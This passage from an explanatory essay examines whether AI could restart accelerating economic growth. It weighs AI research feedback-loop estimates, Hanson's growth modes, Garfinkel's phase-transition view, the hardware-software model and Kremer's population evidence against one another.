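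- The effect of capabilities on research is the increase in research effort for each additional point on the index. Nobody has measured it directly.

The product exceeds 1 if the third quantity is above 1/6.5, which means each point must add more than about 15% to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

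Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to this threshold by starting from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. The best Claude model at that time scored 16 points below Opus 4.8. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56, which is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

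The fourfold figure is probably too high, and the gain in people's productivity overstates the gain for research as a whole, which also depends on computing power. Correcting for either would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average, and the effect seems to be growing. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 10% in total and the last eight had accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would already be slightly above the threshold.

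The result also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year. With research inputs still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and the loop would meet it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and there are signs of such growth. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calibration puts the loop within a factor of about two of the threshold but doesn't show whether it is above or below.

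Even a loop that starts above the threshold might not stay there. The derivation with fixed computing power assumes that an efficient algorithm is equally useful at any scale. There is evidence that recent algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest training runs, about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms only help with more computing power, the software loop will stall without new chips. Experiments also need computing power, and by one estimate they used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. A million additional AI researchers would be of limited use if the number of chips available to test their ideas stayed the same.

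Some parts of the software may also reach their limits before others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum speed, so the code can at most double in speed. If AI is good at improving such code but not at the rest of the research, progress will speed up and then slow down again.

AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without becoming much better at most paid work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Progress in AI could then accelerate without GWP growth accelerating, so the software loop alone is weak support for the view that AI would restore the old growth loop.

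Their model also includes economic loops, in which more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. If the 9% figure is right, these loops would have to supply the remaining strength of about 0.44, but Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating their strength to future work. The loop is clearly running inside AI companies, since their revenues have roughly tripled each year, although investors still fund most of the spending. It is much harder to see in the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

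### How AI workers differ from a growing population

AI workers play the same part in the equations as people, but they would be produced very differently. Raising and training a person takes about two decades. Davidson and colleagues report that successive doublings of world population since the start of the Common Era took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Anyone with the files of a trained AI model can copy it in minutes, so the number of AI workers depends on the chips available to run them.

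Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, almost fifty times as fast as the human population's fastest doubling.

So far, however, this growth has come mostly from spending a larger share of output on chips and from making chips better, rather than from the feedback between output and labour. World output grew by only about 3% a year while the stock of chips multiplied. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP, so its share can still rise. But it can't rise forever, and once it stops, the number of AI workers can grow only as fast as output and chip technology allow.

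Romer pointed out that human skills are rival. A trained AI model is more like a design, because it is expensive to train but can be copied without being trained again. The chips that run it are still rival, but an economy with AI workers could double its skilled workforce without doubling its spending on education, which no growing population could do.

AI labour could make research more productive than the human record suggests. As the research workforce grew, it had to take in less able people, whereas an AI company can run as many copies of its best model as it likes. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that removes this effect from the historical data and raises the estimate of λ/β from about 1/3 to 3/5. A single large AI system might also divide up work better than many separate people. But copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas, which would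 mean more duplicated work and a lower λ.

A larger human population meant more people to think of ideas, and also more farms and workshops in which someone could notice a better way of doing things. If progress depends on this kind of learning from practice, even a vast number of AI researchers in data centres would eventually run short of new information. Their useful results would then grow with the economy's output rather than with their number. This would weaken the software loop much more than the loop through the whole economy, because in the whole economy additional AI workers would also run the farms and workshops.

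In the Malthusian economy, people consumed almost everything they produced, and population grew because some of that consumption went to raising children. AI workers need chips, electricity and repairs, but they draw no wages. Whatever they produce beyond their upkeep goes to their owners, who can invest it in more AI workers. The owners might prefer to spend it, but Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about how people save, the saving rate can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

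AI workers also exist only if someone decides to pay for them, whereas people have children without expecting a profit. An inventor earns money from a new product until someone else makes a better one. If innovations came ever faster, each would be profitable for a shorter time, and eventually further research would no longer pay. In some growth models, this prevents explosive growth even when it is technically possible. Models differ on whether this would happen, and there is no economy with automated research to test them on.

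Politics can also stop investment. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A society could choose to build fewer AI workers than it can afford, much as parents in rich countries chose to have fewer children. Davidson replies that the incentives to remove such limits would be huge, and that only one country would need to do so.

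### Davidson's probabilities

In 2021 Davidson thought it more than 30% likely that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time for explosive growth this century, and more than one third likely that explosive growth would follow if it did. Together these estimates imply a probability of more than 10% for explosive growth by 2100. For the first estimate he could draw on his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecast of about a 70% chance of human-level AI by 2080, and on his own earlier forecast of about 15%, based on comparisons with other technologies. The second estimate allows for obstacles such as regulation, slow physical experiments and scarce materials. He gave these less than a 50% chance of keeping growth below 30%, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

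The first number now looks low. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Such a system would automate AI research but not necessarily physical work, which the AI-worker scenario also requires.

The 2025 probabilities for the separate loops do not update the 10% figure. The closest comparison is between the 80% for chip production and the "more than one third" of 2021, which both rest on the argument about robots that build robots. The 80% is higher partly because it is for a less demanding outcome. It is the chance that AI progress would speed up at all if people did nothing to slow it, while the 2021 figure is the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 30% a year despite every obstacle.

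## The case that AI would start a new growth regime

The machine loop alone, in which robots build more robots, would raise growth to a higher, steady rate. Supporters of the new-regime view think growth has already changed like this at least once, but they disagree about whether that makes another change likely.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes the last two million years as a few long periods of exponential growth. The figures here come from its May 2000 revision. Hanson measured world product by the number of people it could support at a subsistence income. Most of his 54 data points came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated past incomes from population growth. Hanson's only two estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE were about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around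 750,000 BCE.

He began by adding exponentials, each with its own starting size and fixed doubling time. In this model, a fast-growing part of the economy can go unnoticed for a long time if it starts small. If industry starts at a thousandth of the size of farming and doubles every 15 years, it catches up in about 150 years. After the first 50 years, it still adds less than 0.05 percentage points to the economy's annual growth rate.

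A sum of four exponentials fitted the data well. Three matched hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 230,000, 860 and 15 years. The fourth doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, but Hanson couldn't connect it with any particular kind of economy. It seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum of the other three to fit.

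He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that allows for quicker or slower changeovers:

world product = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode and y is the new one. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If a is 1, it is the simple sum. For other values, it helps to look at the growth rate, which is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes. The weight of the new mode is

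y^a / (x^a + y^a)

When x and y are equal, the weight is 50%. If y then grows a thousandfold relative to x, the weight rises to 99.9% when a is 1, but only to 66% when a is 0.094, which is Hanson's estimate for industry. The transition is slow when a is low, because the two modes complement each other, and sharp when a is high, because the new mode replaces the old one. Hanson preferred this version, which needs only three modes.

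| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Growth of world product due to the mode | Speed relative to the mode before | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | about 480-fold | about 150 times | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 190-fold | about 250 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 590-fold | about 140 times | 0.094 |

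Hanson used the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting, with the largest brains doubling in size about every 34 million years. He thought farming replaced hunting abruptly because both needed the same land and labour. But farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and farmers could use much of what industry invented.

The regularity in the table is striking, but the evidence for the hunting row is weak. The estimate of 10,000 people comes from genetic studies, which measure effective population size. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay pointed out that this can fall while the actual number of people rises. The hunting growth rate also depends on the starting date. If the same growth had taken place over the last 200,000 years instead of two million, the hunting economy would have doubled about every 22,000 years, and the farming economy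 would have grown only about 25 times as fast.

The industry row's doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year, which the world has never had. In Hanson's fit the old and new modes have equal weight in 2020, so growth then should have been about halfway between their rates, at 5.7%, and still rising. Hanson repeated in a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, that the world was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. But GWP grew by only 3.4% a year from 1973 to 2019, and growth is close to 3% now. Hanson's data show world product doubling about every 15 years in the late twentieth century, which is faster than this, so the two sets of figures aren't fully comparable. Even so, growth has not risen as the fit implies.

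The preferred fit is also an odd example of a steady regime. With a at 0.094, the growth rate takes more than four centuries to go from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between the farming rate and the industrial rate, so the whole industrial era so far is one long acceleration. In the version with four exponentials, the twentieth century is a steady regime, and this version did better when Hanson tested both using only data up to 1900. It implied 35-fold growth over the following century, compared with 22-fold for the preferred version and 37-fold in his actual data.

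### Why a faster mode would wait

Hanson suggests that faster growth didn't start earlier because a new growth mode may not work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Chance could also play a part. If a larger economy tries more new ways of producing things, it's more likely to find one that allows faster growth. In either case, the change comes when the world economy has reached roughly the right size.

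The new mode would then start as a small sector inside the old economy. For example, populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals grew for several thousand years before farming dominated. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is sceptical of growth modes in general but finds the farming case plausible. People had the food they found and the food they made, and once they made a large amount, growth in that amount determined how fast the total grew.

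For industry, Hanson looked for something that was doubling every 6 to 15 years before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. The number of American engineers has doubled every 10 years. He took this as weak evidence that the industrial mode depends on networks of specialists who share what they know. The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, explained that such a change could escape notice because most of the economy in 1300 was farming, so even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing would have made little difference to total output.

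Most fast-growing sectors never come to dominate the economy because they slow down when they run short of workers, customers or materials from the rest of it. Hanson thought computers might be an exception. Their hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades, and if they could do most human jobs, a shortage of workers would no longer limit their growth.

Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) gives another reason why growth might have two distinct speeds. People would rather consume now than later, so they invest only if the return is high enough to make waiting worthwhile. At ordinary returns, this impatience limits investment and growth is slow. If a technology offered such high returns that people wanted to invest nearly everything they had, only the world's total wealth would limit investment, and growth would be much faster. A machine that does the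 same job as a worker for less money could offer returns that high.

Hanson has long favoured brain emulations as the source of this labour. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to do the work that person could do. Making one requires a very good scan of the brain and a lot of computing power, but no general theory of intelligence. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by such emulations. Whether emulations or other AI systems come first makes little difference to growth, since factories can make the computers that run either.

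Hanson's confidence in the historical pattern has varied. In May 2000 he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely, assuming that growth modes exist and future transitions resemble past ones. In the abstract of another version of the paper, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he stood by the model and still expected the next mode to double the economy every month or faster.

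In that post Hanson also checked the model against prehistory. Some archaeologists had argued that human behaviour changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago, which would add a revolution missing from his model. Newer finds suggested gradual change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. This supports leaving out the additional revolution, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the model, because a continuous acceleration would also produce gradual change. Hanson now described growth as speeding up from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, whereas in his fitted version most of the change from hunting to farming takes about 2,400 years.

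AI has so far resembled the small, fast-growing sector that Hanson described: the number of chips is growing quickly while the world economy grows at its usual pace. Christiano considered a scenario in which an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to total growth, and a year or two later about 10. The growth in chips doesn't show that this will happen, since much of it comes from devoting a rising share of spending to them.

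### A transition with its own causes

Ben Garfinkel agrees with Hanson that the industrial economy grows differently from the farming economy, but he draws a different lesson. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he compares a long, continuous acceleration with what he calls a phase transition. In the phase transition account, some barrier to growth disappeared or some new feedback began, and a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one within a few centuries.

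Garfinkel summarises one such story, told by the economic historian Robert Allen. Expanding trade brought a boom to England, especially in textiles, and wages became unusually high, so employers had a strong reason to replace workers with machines. England also had cheap coal to run the machines, and work in trade and manufacturing had made more people literate and numerate. These conditions made it worth developing steam power and, later, organised research. After that, new technology kept growth going by itself, and the change spread to other countries.

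Garfinkel thinks the Industrial Revolution's start in Britain is evidence against an explanation based on population. China had something like 30 times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, but it made very little technological progress in the same period. Among modern countries, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history, mainly because its institutions were different. Before the Industrial Revolution, every country might have faced barriers to growth as serious as North Korea's.

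The sources of growth were different too. In Garfinkel's reading of Chinese economic history, much of the growth between 200 and 1800 CE came from new crops, such as early-ripening rice and plants from the Americas, and from turning marshes and hillsides into farmland. Better machines mattered much less. Energy supplies were limited until fossil fuels came into wide use. Nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water provided some more, but nobody could store that energy or move it far.

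If these were the causes, we can learn little about AI from the Industrial Revolution. England's wages and coal would explain why growth rose when it did, but they give no reason to expect another rise after a certain number of doublings. Garfinkel concluded that people have less reason to expect an explosion of growth than they might otherwise think. Unlike Hanson, who describes smooth exponential growth within each era, he thinks it more likely that growth in the earlier eras was irregular and stayed below some rough maximum.

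This position is more modest than a prediction that growth won't rise again. Garfinkel considers the phase transition only about as plausible as a noisy, continuous acceleration. When Roodman pressed him on the forecast, he said that someone fully convinced of the episodic account could ask how likely another jump was, given that growth had jumped twice. He thought the probability should be above 50%, though it would depend on one's starting assumptions. His argument mostly weakens attempts to infer the date and speed of a new regime from the old ones, so a case for an AI regime would have to rest on what AI can do.

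### When land stopped limiting output

Economists have also explained changes of regime by which inputs production needs. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) models an economy with a single good and two ways of making it. The Malthus technology uses land, labour and capital. The Solow technology, named after the growth theorist Robert Solow, uses only labour and capital. People use whichever is profitable, and both technologies improve over time.

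At first the Solow technology is too unproductive to be worth using. Suppose a factory that spends $100 on workers and machines can make only $20 worth of goods. Wages stay roughly constant, because population growth cancels out any improvement in farming. If factory methods improve by 0.5% a year, it takes about 320 years for the factory to cover its costs. During that time nobody builds one, so the progress has no effect on output. Once factories cover their costs, they spread, and land stops limiting production. Population growth then no longer reduces income per person by much, and living standards start to rise. In the long run, the economy grows at a steady rate.

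In Hansen and Prescott's model, the growth regime changes even though the model's structure stays the same. They show that the transition is inevitable as long as productivity keeps growing. A gradual improvement in productivity can therefore cause a fairly sudden change in economic growth, which would be hard to predict from earlier growth.

An obvious gap in the model is that factory methods improve for centuries without anyone using them. It also assumes that both technologies exist from the start, so it doesn't explain where the better one came from or whether there will be another. But it shows clearly what a new regime could be. Growth changes when people find a way to produce without a scarce input, which was land for farmers and is human labour in a modern economy.

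### Hardware and software

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They divide the inputs to production by what they do:

output = F(hardware, software)

Hardware is anything that performs physical action, including muscles and machines. Software is the instructions for that action, whether they come from a human brain or a computer. Production needs both, and neither is a good substitute for the other. For example, a crane can't lift anything without instructions, and extra instructions are of little use without more cranes. Within each group, however, people and machines can replace each other.

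The scarcer of the two inputs limits growth, and which one is scarcer has changed over time.

| Stage | Main hardware | Main software | What limits growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farming | Muscles and land | Human brains | Hardware |
| Industry, from about 1800 | Machines | Human brains | Software |
| Full automation | Machines and computers | AI running on computers | Hardware, especially computers |

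In the farming economy, better ideas could raise output per person only up to a ceiling, because people could not increase the physical power available to each worker. Engines removed this limit. Machines then became plentiful relative to the people who could direct them, so education became more valuable and wages rose. Growth settled at the rate at which ideas made human thinking more productive. If AI can do all cognitive work, software will also become plentiful, because people can copy a program onto every available computer. Growth will then depend on how fast the economy can build computers and other machines.

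Growth would be constant in that last stage. Suppose $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, owners reinvest half of that output in machines, and $5 worth of machines wears out. The stock of machines then grows by $20, or 20%, and output grows at the same rate. The next year, the same proportions apply to a larger stock, so growth is again 20%. Growiec and colleagues suggest that the real economy might double every two to three years.

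The restored-loop view starts from the same automated economy but reaches a different result because it treats ideas differently. In its equation, technology multiplies the output of all other inputs without limit, so better ideas always make machines more productive. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, ideas improve only software, and improving software adds almost nothing to output when it is already plentiful.

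They defend this assumption with physics. Moving a load or carrying out a computation takes a minimum amount of energy, so machines can't become more efficient forever. If a new chip does twice as many calculations, they count it as twice as much hardware, and someone still has to build it. They acknowledge that if technology could improve hardware without limit, growth would keep accelerating, as in the restored-loop view.

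A limit on efficiency could still be a long way off. Growiec and colleagues matched the model to American data for 1968–2019 using an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between hardware and software. With their settings, unlimited software would raise the output of a given amount of hardware about 60-fold above its average for those years. Getting halfway to that ceiling would take about 46,000 times as much software per unit of hardware. With an elasticity of 0.6, a common estimate for capital and labour, the ceiling would be only about 3.4-fold, and getting halfway there would take roughly three times as much software.

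This matters because the output of each machine determines how fast machines can multiply. While that output is rising, growth can speed up. At 0.83, an automated economy could accelerate for a long time before its growth rate became constant, and meanwhile would look much like a restored loop. At 0.6, it would settle into the new regime much sooner. Growiec and colleagues chose 0.83 rather than measuring it directly. They set it, along with other values, so that the model roughly matched GDP growth, labour's share of income and the pay gap between manual and cognitive work.

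The same data show that the economy was far from full automation in 2019. Growth in human cognitive work accounted for about 42% of American economic growth over the period, and growth in digital software for 28%. The two were poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.36, so more software made human thinking more valuable. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec predicts that they will become substitutes once AI can do every essential cognitive task. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same framework to show that if people still have to do some of those tasks, their work continues to limit output.

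Growiec and colleagues treat AI as part of a revolution that began around 1980, when computers came into general use. They compare it with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which came well after the first steam-powered factories. If they are right, the shift to a new regime began decades ago and AI would complete it. In their model, each revolution changes which input is scarce, but they don't explain what causes the revolutions. They think a later breakthrough in computing or energy could raise growth again, perhaps until the economy doubles in a matter of days, a possibility Hanson has discussed.

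### Is a series of regimes too complicated?

Hanson's preferred fit has eight parameters: a starting size and a growth rate for each of three exponentials, plus two values of a. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Christiano objected that a model with so many adjustable numbers should fit the data well whether or not it is true. He also thought that, before looking at the data, any particular set of eight values was less likely to be right than a simpler rule. He found a growth rate that rises continuously, with random ups and downs, at least as natural as one that jumps twice.

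Hanson compared his model with a hyperbola, which needs only two or three adjustable numbers. The average error was 10% for the hyperbola and 1.7% for his preferred fit, and the few extra adjustable numbers in his model don't easily explain the gap. But the hyperbola was a weak comparison because it was a smooth curve that reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's later version allows for random shocks, and Christiano expects it to fit better than separate exponentials in a fair test, though he didn't run one.

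Roodman added that Hanson never specified how the errors in his model should behave, which makes it hard to judge how well the model fits. Hanson says his main errors come in waves lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Data points within a wave tend to fall on the same side of the model's curve, so the 54 data points provide much less evidence than 54 independent ones would.

Christiano's other main objection concerns the period after 1500, which has the best data. Growth rose over several centuries and passed through many intermediate rates. Separate exponentials with quick changes between them fit this pattern badly. Garfinkel replied that a transition shouldn't be expected to follow a tidy curve, especially for the whole world, because new methods reached different countries at different times. Crops from the Americas also gave population a large boost at the start of the period, and much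 of the data before 1800 is still guesswork.

This reply defends the general idea of a transition better than it defends Hanson's model. Hanson could match the slow rise only by setting the parameter *a* very low, which led his model to predict 5.7% growth in 2020 that didn't happen. Roodman's continuous model also overpredicts recent growth, and by more than Hanson's, since its fitted values imply growth of about 7% at the 2019 level of GWP.

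Christiano also questioned why anyone would start with three exponentials. He suspected the idea came from the popular belief in an agricultural and an industrial revolution, and he thought people who distrust ancient population figures should distrust that belief too. Garfinkel answered that historians base their belief in the two revolutions on much more than estimates of world output, though he admitted their evidence is also far from great.

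Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about what to conclude from a long list of causes. Garfinkel had named differences in energy, transport, education, finance, politics, attitudes to commerce and organised research. Christiano pointed out that if all of these affect growth and each changes at its own time, growth will rise gradually, so a jump requires some reason for them to change together. Garfinkel thought they had changed within the same few centuries, and that some had set off others, as in Allen's account. He conceded that the explanations remain unsatisfying.

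Roodman accepts that growth may have risen in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. His objection was theoretical, because he had seen no simple set of equations that produces such episodes from the state of the economy. In Hanson's formula, each mode grows on its own schedule from the beginning, so the industrial economy must already have existed two million years ago. In the version with four exponentials, industry doubles every 15 years and could support about a billion people by 1903, which leads to the absurd result that it could support only one person around 1450, thirty doublings earlier.

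Hansen and Prescott's model partly answers him. Its equations don't change, and people switch technologies because of the costs they face. Garfinkel mentions several other models with similar transitions, including some in which workers start investing in education once there is enough machinery to make it worthwhile. But each of these models produces the change its builders designed it to produce. None generates a series of regimes, so none implies that another regime must follow the industrial one.

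Over whole eras, Hanson's steps and Roodman's curve differ less than they appear to. In Hanson's table, the growth rate doubled about 0.9 times for every doubling of world product, both from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. In the growth equation, that is an average B of about 0.9, between Roodman's 0.55 and Kremer's 1. Roodman noted that a continuing series of ever faster modes would also reach infinity at a finite date, since each would last only a small fraction as long as the one before. Hanson extends the series by only one mode because he expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades after that.

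## Why growth stopped speeding up in the twentieth century

AI can restore the old loop only if the loop existed and its loss ended the acceleration. The four main explanations of why growth stopped speeding up each lead to a different expectation about AI.

| Explanation | Why the acceleration ended | What AI labour would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer births | Higher output stopped bringing more people, and so more inventors | Make growth accelerate again, because output can pay for AI workers |
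| Harder ideas | Each improvement took more research than the last, and research effort couldn't keep up | Make growth accelerate only while it adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find |
| A finished transition | Growth rose while industry replaced farming, then settled at industry's own rate | Restore nothing, though it could begin another transition |
| Energy and resources | Fossil fuels allowed a burst of growth, but supplies of energy and materials couldn't keep accelerating | Raise growth only as far as energy and materials allow |

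The third explanation has a more pessimistic version. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one commenter suggested that only a limited number of transformative inventions are possible and that people made most of them in the last 200 years. Growth would then fall back towards zero. Anton Howes made a related point about individual technologies. When tractors replaced ploughs, the first few hundred farms gained a lot, part-time farmers gained less, and eventually every farm that could use a tractor had one. On this view, long-run growth is a series of one-off gains and stays steady only if new ones keep arriving.

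Resource scarcity doesn't easily explain why growth became steady. Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy, with sunlight replenishing them and production using them up. Growth accelerated as before, but then resources plunged and output fell with them. He hoped this was unrealistic, since people can switch to other sources of energy, and the simulation doesn't let them change their behaviour. Growth at the frontier has instead been steady for 150 years. If resources were the main constraint, their owners would probably also receive a large and rising share of income, but they receive less than 5%.

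### Do the dates fit?

Fertility in rich countries began its lasting decline around 1880. Growth in income per person at the frontier has been steady since the late nineteenth century. World population growth kept rising until 1968, when it peaked at 2.1% a year.

The first two dates are close together, which seems to support the explanation from births, but the gap may be too short. Children born in 1880 would have started work around 1900, so fewer births that year could not have reduced the number of inventors before then. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, technology is likely to keep speeding up for some time after population growth starts to fall, because earlier population increases still have an effect. Falling births should therefore have ended the acceleration decades later. The record doesn't rule out such a delay, since it is hard to say exactly when frontier growth became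 steady. The pattern is clearest for the United States, and Davidson notes that it is less striking for England and Western Europe.

The third date is harder to explain. World population growth rose from about 0.8% a year in 1900 to 2.1% in 1968. If people anywhere can contribute ideas, the number of potential inventors was growing faster, yet income growth at the frontier didn't speed up.

In the United States, as Roodman points out, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew steadily, by an average of 1.7% a year. This makes it hard to attribute the steadiness of growth to population alone. Falling births could still explain why growth stopped speeding up, because Americans also use ideas from abroad and a rising share of them went into research.

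The timing of the fall in birth rates fits GWP better. Birth rates fell later in poorer countries, and GWP grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, close to the peak in population growth. After 1973, GWP growth fell by 1.5 percentage points, from 4.9% to 3.4% a year. Population growth fell by only about 0.4 points, from about 1.9% a year in 1950–1970 to about 1.5% in 1970–2023, so it directly accounts for less than a third of the decline. Most of the rest came from slower growth in income per person, including the end of rapid catch-up in countries such as Japan.

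No single cause fits all three dates. Falling births can explain the first and the third, since births fell at different times in different countries. But frontier growth also stayed steady while world population growth more than doubled, which needs another explanation, such as new ideas becoming harder to find or a finished transition. An energy limit fits worst. It could have contributed to the slowdown after 1973, the year of the first oil crisis, but frontier growth had already been steady for decades.

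### Five regions cut off from one another

We need evidence that the loop existed before we ask whether it broke. Kremer's best evidence that more people produce more ideas comes from comparing isolated regions, so it doesn't depend on estimates of world population growth. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea level and cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans arrived.

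Kremer had no population counts for these regions in 10,000 BCE, so he used land area instead. He assumed that the regions all started with the same technology and population density.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's calculated density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
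| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | – |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, as did Tasmanians, who lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

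That figure only rules out a random order. Any other advantage of large regions would produce the same ranking. For example, Davidson mentions that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia. This alone could explain why Australians didn't develop farming. A large landmass will usually have more species to choose from, so the ranking can't separate the effect of more species from the effect of more people.

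Domesticable species don't explain the difference between Tasmania and mainland Australia, however, since neither had farming. Tasmanians even lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. Kremer gives their population as between 1,200 and 5,000, and a group that small can easily lose a skill when the few people who have it die. This is good evidence that population size affected technology in very small societies, but much weaker evidence that a society of 200 million invents twice as much as one of 100 million.

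The simple model also predicts the regions' population densities less well than their ranking. It reaches the Old World's actual density by 1500 only if population growth rises by 3.35 percentage points for each additional billion people. Kremer's regression on world population gave 0.524, less than a sixth of that. The model's calculated density for the Americas is also less than a sixth of the estimate for 1500. Kremer suggested that poor data or differences in land quality might be responsible, but acknowledged that the simple equation for research could be wrong.

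China is the most awkward case for the theory. Its population grew rapidly in the eighteenth century, helped by potatoes and maize from the Americas. Yet Garfinkel cites estimates that its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and that income per person fell by about a quarter. Paul Christiano replied that a model of the last 10,000 years can't be expected to be accurate to within a few centuries for a particular country. He thought China might well have industrialised within 500 or 1,000 years if Europe hadn't done so first. This defence is reasonable, but a model with such wide margins is hard to test against history.

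### Was growth accelerating before the industrial revolution?

Everyone in this debate agrees that growth rose around the industrial revolution. Kremer's distinctive claim is that it had already been rising for thousands of years, and only early data can test this.

Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE and concluded that they ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He then asked what the figures would show if they were accurate. He fitted the equation

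growth rate of population = a × P^b

to data starting in 10,000 BCE. Here P is population, and b plays the same part as B in Roodman's equation for GWP, so growth accelerates if b is above 0. Using only data up to 1700, he found a range for b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Only when he included data up to about 1750 was b clearly above zero.

A positive b in Kremer's regression over all of history can't distinguish a long acceleration from a single jump in growth, which undermines a common reading of the result. Suppose population didn't grow at all before 1700 and grew by a steady 2% a year afterwards. Fitting the equation to the whole period would still give a b above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once.

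Kremer had used data going back a million years, given longer intervals more weight, and found a positive relationship at every date after 4000 BCE. When Garfinkel weighted his data by interval length, he also got a positive result for most of the period, but it depended mostly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that interval, the result disappeared until about the industrial revolution.

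Roodman objected that much of Garfinkel's essay tests whether b is 1, as in Kremer's simple model. Growth also accelerates without limit if b is 0.3, though more slowly. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. His range for b in the period up to 1700 rules out Kremer's value of 1, but it is compatible with either no acceleration or fairly strong acceleration.

The acceleration in Kremer's data before 1600 depends heavily on a single guess, the world's population in 1 CE. Kremer's figure of 170 million implies that population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600, so the growth rate roughly doubled. If the population in 1 CE was instead 255 million, an error of the size that Christiano considered plausible, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.047%, and almost all of the acceleration disappears. If it was 300 million, growth slowed down.

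Archaeologists can also estimate past populations from the number of human remains, pieces of charcoal and other finds dated to each period. Garfinkel looked at several such studies. Most showed a large burst of growth, often attributed to the start of intensive farming in the region. In many cases, population then stayed flat or fell. During the bursts, population grew about as fast as it is usually estimated to have grown from 1 to 1500 CE. This looks more like a series of jumps than a steady acceleration.

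Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for deciding between the two accounts. Christiano trusted the data even less, because when people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind. He also suspected that researchers had dated the start of "intensive" farming by when population began to grow rapidly.

### A change around 1700

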